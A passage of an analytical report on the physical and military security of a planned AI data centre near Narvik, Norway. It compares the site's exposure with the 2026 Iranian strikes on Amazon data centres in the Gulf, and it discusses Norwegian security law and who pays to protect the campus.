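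PST has not recorded any attempted sabotage against Norwegian targets, according to InternetUA. It discusses the Bremanger dam intrusion under influence operations, which may explain why it doesn't count that case as attempted sabotage. PST has also found that people connected to Russian intelligence were mapping infrastructure and possible targets in Norway. It hasn't named the sites, so outsiders can't know whether Kvandal is one of them.

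The campus depends on energy infrastructure that matches PST's list. The commercial data centre itself is not an obvious match, although Microsoft sells cloud services to armed forces, including the Pentagon.

An American company that moved to Norway would still face some threat from Iran. PST thinks Iran may attack Western interests in Norway through property damage or destructive hacking, perhaps by hiring Swedish criminal gangs. A gang could set fire to a generator but would not be capable of an attack like Iran's on Amazon in the Gulf.

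### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Iranian drones hit American data centres in the Gulf within days of the start of Iran's war with the United States and Israel in February 2026. The first strike on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), came on 1 March. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS initially said that "objects" had hit a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. About 60 AWS services went down in the region.

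Two days later, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's fuller account. Drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Later articles sometimes describe all three as direct hits. The attacks damaged buildings and power equipment, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Customers lost banking, payment and delivery services.

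| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | Drones damage two AWS sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Amazon |
| 23–24 March | Nearby drone activity disrupts AWS in Bahrain again | Amazon, without confirming direct damage |
| April | Iran threatens Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies, and then Stargate UAE | Iran |
| 21 July | Iran says cruise missiles have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain | Iran only |
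| 15 September | AWS says it can't restore some customers' data | Amazon |

Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports the second disruption in March. The July attack is much less certain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for it, and the outage does not confirm it because AWS's Bahrain region had already been offline for months. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* later treated the strike as fact.

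Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the attacks on Amazon by accusing the company of supporting the American armed forces, which do use AWS for some of their work. Kahn reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Nobody has shown whether the attacks interrupted any military computing.

Services were still down in mid-September, more than six months after the first strike. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline. In the UAE, AWS gave up on recovering data held only in one of its three availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and network connections. Having several zones lets a customer withstand a fire or flood at one of them, but it offers less protection in a war, when an enemy can target several.

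Most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Those whose only copy was in the wrong zone lost it permanently, as Markovic (2026) also reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment but has given no date for restoring service.

An outage that long would be expensive at Narvik. Under Microsoft's first contract, rent comes to about $670 million for 198 days, the time from the first strike to AWS's September announcement. It would take nine years to save that much on electricity by running the data centre in Narvik instead of Germany.

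### How the Gulf and its customers responded

AWS told its customers to move their work out of the region, and the Emirati government started redesigning its largest AI project. In April, Iran's armed forces had published a video with a map purportedly showing the Stargate UAE construction site. In September, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), said the 5 GW campus around Stargate UAE would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains.

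The first gigawatt should continue at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42 says work is going as planned, and OpenAI also reports good progress. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease by September. If that is right, OpenAI was no more firmly committed in Abu Dhabi than it had been in Narvik.

A network of smaller sites would be harder to destroy than one large campus, but it would give up some of the Gulf's advantage of having several gigawatts in one place, and it would need more fibre, guards and air defence.

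Putting the chips inside a mountain also gives only partial protection, because their heat has to come out and the cooling equipment usually stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Narvik's cooling units are easy to see from space, and if Nscale builds its seawater plant, the intake and pumps will be another weak point.

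*UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026), an article in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that speakers at a June forum said major companies would not abandon their Gulf investments. Construction has continued so far, which supports their view. But they spoke before fighting resumed in July and before AWS wrote off its customers' data. A company may also finish a data centre it has already started for reasons that wouldn't persuade it to start another.

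### Is Narvik safer with NATO next door?

Narvik is within range of Russian cruise missiles, which can fly well over 1,000 kilometres. It is about 450 kilometres from the nearest Russian territory and 650 from Severomorsk, the headquarters of Russia's Northern Fleet. Stargate UAE is only about 250 kilometres from the Iranian coast, but the extra distance does not put Narvik out of reach. Narvik is safer than Abu Dhabi because Russia is not at war with Norway and an attack on Norway could bring in the rest of NATO.

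NATO membership also makes Narvik useful to an army. Its harbour stays free of ice, and a railway connects it to the iron mines at Kiruna in Sweden. Germany and the Allies fought over the town in 1940 because of that ore. Since Finland and Sweden joined NATO, the harbour and railway have also offered a route for troops and supplies from the Atlantic into both countries. The railway is easy to block. A derailment on the Swedish side closed it for about two months from December 2023.

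Evenes air base is roughly 35 kilometres west of the campus. Norwegian F-35 fighters stand ready there to meet Russian aircraft, and P-8 patrol planes fly from it to hunt submarines. A defence agreement between the United States and Norway covers both Evenes and the nearby naval station at Ramsund. In a war, Russia would have strong reasons to attack Evenes early.

A missile aimed at Evenes is unlikely to hit Kvandal by accident. The larger danger is that an enemy trying to disable the port and the base might attack the region's power lines and substations, which would also cut off the data centre's electricity.

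Microsoft's military contracts could also give Russia the excuse that Iran used against Amazon. Abu Dhabi is an uncomfortable parallel. Iran targeted Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and, according to Reuters' sources, is near Stargate UAE. Iran doesn't appear to have hit the AI campus, but it threatened to despite the base nearby.

The air defences at Evenes offer the campus limited protection. The Norwegian NASAMS missiles there are meant to defend the base against aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. Kvandal is 35 kilometres away, near the edge of their range or beyond it, depending on the missile.

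In peacetime, the forces nearby attract spies. PST expects Russian intelligence to become more active because of Norway's growing number of military targets and allied exercises. Russian ships can't use the port of Narvik, because the only ones Norway admits are fishing vessels, and only at three harbours further north. But PST considers Russian crews on ships registered in other countries a significant threat. Foreign bulk carriers regularly sail up the fjord past both bases to collect iron ore.

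NATO membership makes Norway as a whole safer by making an attack less likely. But this site is 35 kilometres from a major air base, which probably makes it less safe, particularly if deterrence fails. A data centre elsewhere in Norway, farther from military bases, would have the same NATO protection but would usually pay more for electricity.

Narvik still looks much safer than the Gulf. Iran has already damaged American data centres there, whereas Russia has not openly attacked a NATO country in more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine. But one war is too little evidence to calculate a yearly risk, and Norway has too few large AI data centres for the absence of attacks to mean much.

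A small difference in risk could outweigh the savings from cheaper electricity. The half of Narvik that lenders have agreed to finance will cost $4.3 billion to $5.4 billion, based on the IEA's figures. Each additional percentage point in the yearly chance of losing it would cost an average of $43 million to $54 million a year, compared with the $73 million saved on electricity by choosing Narvik over Germany. For Stargate UAE's $30 billion first phase, each percentage point would cost an average of $300 million a year. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owner would have to buy special cover or bear the risk itself.

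### Who has to protect the campus

Norway requires every registered data centre to maintain adequate security, but leaves much of the detail to the operator. In practice, the operator pays for fences, access controls, cameras, backup power and emergency plans. Kahn points out that such measures mainly stop people on the ground; they would do nothing against a drone.

The Security Act is stricter. A ministry can place a company under it if an essential national function depends on that company, and can have individual buildings classified by how critical they are. The owner must then combine barriers, alarms and guards so that intruders can't reach anything vital before help arrives. Some staff may need official clearance. The owner normally pays for these measures too. The police are still responsible for dealing with an attack in peacetime, and can ask the armed forces for help.

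No public decision appears to designate Kvandal as vital to national security, and an unpublished one would be surprising now. The act protects functions that Norway depends on. The campus isn't running yet and is rented to an American company, so it probably doesn't perform such a function. A small telephone exchange could currently have a better claim to protection, even though the data centre is worth $10 billion. The case for designating Kvandal would become much stronger if Norwegian hospitals or ministries came to rely on it.

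Separate rules cover the electricity supply. NVE requires grid companies to protect substations according to their importance. The companies recover the cost through grid rent, so nearby households and businesses help pay to protect Nscale's power supply.

The state pays for air defence and decides where to put it. The UAE may build interceptors and jamming equipment into its AI sites, but Norway has announced no such plan for Kvandal. Nscale can't provide this protection itself, because Norwegian law generally prohibits private companies from jamming radio signals, even those controlling a drone above their own buildings.
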